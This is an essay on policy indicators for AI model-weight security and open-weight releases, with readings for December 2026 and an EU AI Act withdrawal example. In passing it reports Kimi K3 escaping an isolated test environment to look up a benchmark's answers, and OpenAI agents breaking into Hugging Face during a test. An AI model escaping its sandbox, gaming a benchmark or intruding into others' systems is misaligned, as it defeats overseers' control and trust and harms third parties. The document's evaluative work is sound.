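*Lag on a dangerous capability* is the time from when the first closed model reaches a set level of that capability to when the first downloadable model does. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI measure this lag for hacking. Their results differ, so a regulator should use the shortest independent result from the past six months. This choice is deliberately pessimistic. Leveson recommends worst-case analysis because people tend to overlook severe but less likely outcomes.

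For hacking, a lag of less than six months should count as failure. Defenders had only three to four months between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, so six months is a modest minimum. For biology, the threshold should be two years, because protecting a whole population from a new disease can take years.

The hacking figure is fairly robust. When UK AISI repeated its short-task comparison with all 96 of its tasks and 20 times as many tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed one. The figure's main limitation is that it leaves out unreleased models, which can make the true lag longer, as Raschka notes.

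*Match with a restricted model* records whether an open-weight model has matched a model that its developer or a government kept from the public because of a dangerous ability. By this indicator, the premise fails when two independent tests of that ability show no clear difference between the models. Two tests are needed because a model can be unusually good or bad at a single benchmark.

The best comparison for hacking dates from July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. But on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 2.4 times as many tasks as K3. The same improvement on ExploitBench would bring it to about 78%, level with the American models of July. Improvements on one test rarely carry over exactly to another, and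 Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, but the July result is too old to show how large the gap is now.

General ability should not count for this indicator, although it is easier to measure. On general tests, K3.1 Pro has overtaken Fable 5, which the US government forced offline. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro also outscored Muse Wonder, which Meta keeps closed partly for security reasons. But the US government acted against Fable 5 because of its hacking skills, and a model can be better overall yet worse at hacking.

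*Hardware cost* is the price of the cheapest equipment on which someone could privately run the best open-weight model. Anyone can estimate it from the size of the weight files and the price of chips. RAND gives a lone professional attacker a budget of $10,000, so a cost at or below that figure should count as failure. K3.1 Pro needs at least twenty 80-gigabyte chips, which would have to cost $500 or less each to fit that budget. They currently cost many times that.

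This indicator misses people who run models on rented hardware. In tests by Amazon, K3.1 Pro cost an average of $1.58 per software task. AISI puts the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. Private hardware still deserves its own indicator because people who own it don't depend on a hosting company, which can turn customers away. The indicator also misses smaller models that reach the same level later, which Epoch AI found can happen within a year.

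The *share of developers publishing their best model* is measured among the companies behind the highest-ranked models. Half is a reasonable threshold for failure, because a rule that needs closed weights then applies to only half of the leading developers. Of eight prominent developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta keep their best model closed, while the other half, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, appear to publish theirs.

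The share depends on which developers are on the list. Including Amazon and Reflection AI raises it to six in ten. Amazon's comparison would give an even higher figure, because it compares eight open-weight models with closed models from only two companies. A regulator should therefore take the list from an independent ranking and fix it in advance. The share also doesn't show which model is ahead. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index by 31 points, so the best model was closed even if half the developers were open-weight.

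### Are the weights secured?

*Externally checked security* is the highest RAND security level that an outside team has confirmed by trying to break in. The indicator should track the frontier model developer with the weakest security, because a thief can choose whom to attack. Anything below SL3 should count as failure, because SL3 protects against criminal groups and insiders, who are more likely than states to sell or publish what they steal.

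No developer appears to have published such a check, so there is no data for this indicator. Even a good result would describe a developer's defences on only one date, and attackers' tools improve quickly. The check would also need to cover the cloud companies that store the weights.

*Confirmed losses and time to disclosure* counts known thefts and leaks of frontier weights over the past two years and measures how long each took to become public. The sources are company announcements, court records and incident reports. A single loss should count as failure, because nobody can take back the copy. A delay of more than 30 days should also count. Open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones in December, so an authority that hears within a month still has most of that time to warn defenders.

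No theft of frontier weights has come to light, so we can't measure how long the public would take to learn of one. In related cases, the public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion within days, but of an earlier breach at OpenAI only after more than a year.

*Number of organisations holding copies* includes the developer, its cloud hosts and any customer who has received the weights. More than five should count as failure. If each holder had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, five holders would together have this chance:

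1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

If each holder of a model's weights had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak among ten holders would be about 10%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the LLaMA and Miqu leaks both came from outside recipients, so the number of holders matters. Closed developers don't publish that number. Press reports about OpenAI's use of Google's cloud and CoreWeave suggest that three or more companies may hold some of OpenAI's weights. The number of holders doesn't measure how many employees at each company can access the weights.

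### What if a theft leaves no sign?

A lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence of security, for the reasons given earlier. Leveson also warns against relying mainly on past incidents to find leading indicators. At Bhopal, the useful warning sign was that someone had turned off the refrigeration unit, which was visible before any gas escaped. The security check and the number of copies are similar indicators for weights, because both describe conditions that make theft easier, whether or not one has happened.

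A staged theft would be a more direct substitute. A developer could store a decoy file as large as the real weights, hire a team to copy it, and record whether its security staff noticed and how quickly. It would take many such exercises to prove much. If the staff catch ten attempts out of ten, their true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because staff with that rate would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). To show by the same standard that they catch at least 90%, they would need to stop 29 attempts in a row.

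Several imperfect checks can also work together. Dewar and colleagues recommend more than one signpost for each assumption. Suppose that three separate checks would each reveal 30% of thefts. All three would miss a theft with this probability:

0.7³ ≈ 34%

Together they would therefore reveal about 66% of thefts. In the earlier example, five developers had a 37% chance of at least one theft in three years. That chance fell to 29% if no theft was reported, assuming the public would hear of 30% of thefts. If the public would hear of 66% instead, the chance falls to about 17%.

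The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. The oil rig Deepwater Horizon had more than one means of stopping a blowout, but Leveson notes that a shared weakness could disable them together. Likewise, if three security checks rely on the same computer logs, an intruder who alters the logs defeats all three.

Developers also have an interest in looking secure, which makes their own reports less trustworthy as indicators. Even honest staff may play down a warning that conflicts with their goals. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert on 27 June 2026, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Dewar and colleagues suggest having people outside the planners' organisation monitor some signposts, and those for security are good candidates.

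### Is the holder answerable?

*Share of open releases tested first* is the proportion of leading open-weight models for which an independent body published test results on dangerous abilities before the weights came out. Any share below 100% should count as failure, because an attacker could use a model that wasn't tested first.

Kimi K3 is the only clear case among the seven large models listed earlier that were released since June 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Adding GLM-5 and GLM-5.3, which Lambert includes in a timeline of important releases, lowers the share from one in seven to one in nine.

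A test can also be too narrow. The two institutes examined only K3's hacking ability. Constantin reports that in August, after the weights were public, K3 drew attention for escaping an isolated test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. The July assessment doesn't mention such behaviour.

Developers' own tests don't count towards this share, because outsiders often can't verify them. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta reported such an assessment for Muse Spark Open in 2026, but published the weights before the full evaluation report.

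The *share of developers within the rule's reach* must be calculated separately for each rule. A developer counts if the rule applies to it and the regulator can enforce the rule in practice, for example through the company's local offices or revenue. Any share below 100% should count as failure, because a single developer outside the rule can release weights like those the others keep closed.

Three of the seven releases clearly qualify under the EU AI Act, assuming the models carry systemic risk. They come from Mistral, which is French, and from Meta and Amazon, which have large businesses in Europe. Moonshot and Z.ai may have legal duties too, but the EU would find it harder to enforce them. Under California's SB 53, the share could be close to zero, since Ergo and Muse Spark Open probably fall below its compute threshold. This indicator doesn't cover anyone else who has a copy, including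 hosts and people who retrain the model.

### The readings for December 2026

| Indicator | Level that counts as failure | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on a dangerous capability | Under 6 months for hacking; under 2 years for biology | 3 to 7 months for hacking; probably under a year for biology | Failed for hacking; probably failed for biology |
| Match with a restricted model | No clear difference on two independent tests | K3 far behind in July; no independent result for K3.1 Pro | Out of date |
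| Hardware cost | $10,000 or less | At least twenty 80-gigabyte chips | Holds |
| Developers publishing their best model | Half or more | 4 of 8 | Failed narrowly |
| Externally checked security | Below SL3 | No published check | No reading |
| Confirmed losses and time to disclosure | One loss, or a delay of more than 30 days | No confirmed loss | Holds, on weak evidence |
| Organisations holding copies | More than 5 | Not published | No reading |
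| Open releases tested first | Less than all | 1 clear case in 7 | Failed |
| Developers within the rule's reach | Less than all | 3 of 7 for the EU AI Act | Failed for that Act |

The security indicators are the least informative, because two have no reading and the third relies on an absence of reports. The other indicators rest on better evidence. Counting the failures would still be a poor summary, because a rule may depend on only one of the three assumptions, and a single failure can defeat it.

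### Could the EU still withdraw a dangerous model?

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider withdraw a model. It is a good test of the table because it depends on all three assumptions. Suppose the Commission is worried about models that can take over a corporate network without human help.

1. **Fix the level of ability.** AISI's two exercises offer a lower and a higher one: "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy.

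2. **Look for a downloadable model at that level.** Kimi K3 has completed "The Last Ones", though only once in ten attempts. Withdrawing every closed model would therefore not remove this ability, and the check can stop here for the lower level. No open-weight model is known to have solved Zero Energy.

3. **Check whether anyone may have stolen a model at that level.** GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed, have solved Zero Energy. Nobody has reported a theft of their weights, but nobody has published an outside check of their security either. The Commission can only assume that they are secure.

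4. **Check whether the developer is answerable.** OpenAI sells both models in Europe, so the Commission can fine it for refusing a request.

In December 2026, the Commission could therefore probably still take the higher level of ability off the European market, but not the lower one.

The two indicators about open releases do not affect this result yet, but they give some early warning. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and K3.1 Pro did well on Moonshot's exploit test. All three come from Chinese developers. If a successor to one of these models solves Zero Energy, its developer will probably be a company that the Commission has trouble compelling, and the model may be released without a published independent test.

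### One reading for each capability

The example gives two answers for hacking alone, and other abilities would add more. AISI says its hacking results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. Readers cannot rely on general scores either. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Amazon found that K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, they scored 13.1 and 72.6. The average of the two tests puts K3.1 Pro 28 points behind, which is far from its gap on either test.

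A regulator should therefore keep a separate record for each dangerous ability. For the "unpublished" part of the premise, it would look like this:

| Ability | Available in a downloadable model? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete "The Last Ones" | Yes, since 27 July 2026 | Good: a direct test, but only one success in ten attempts |
| Solve Zero Energy | Not as far as anyone has reported | Fair: no published result for the newest open-weight models |
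| Write exploits as well as the best closed models of July 2026 | Not in July; unknown since K3.1 Pro | Out of date |
| Reach OpenAI's High level in biology | Probably, since about June 2026 | Weak: few direct comparisons and small trials with people |
| Give material help with chemical weapons | Unknown | Very weak: mostly multiple-choice questions |

The gap between open-weight and closed models on very long tasks is worth tracking alongside the hacking tests. If open-weight models stall in AISI's simulated attack because they cannot sustain a long plan, a sharp rise in their scores on long tasks would be an early sign that they will soon get further in the attack.
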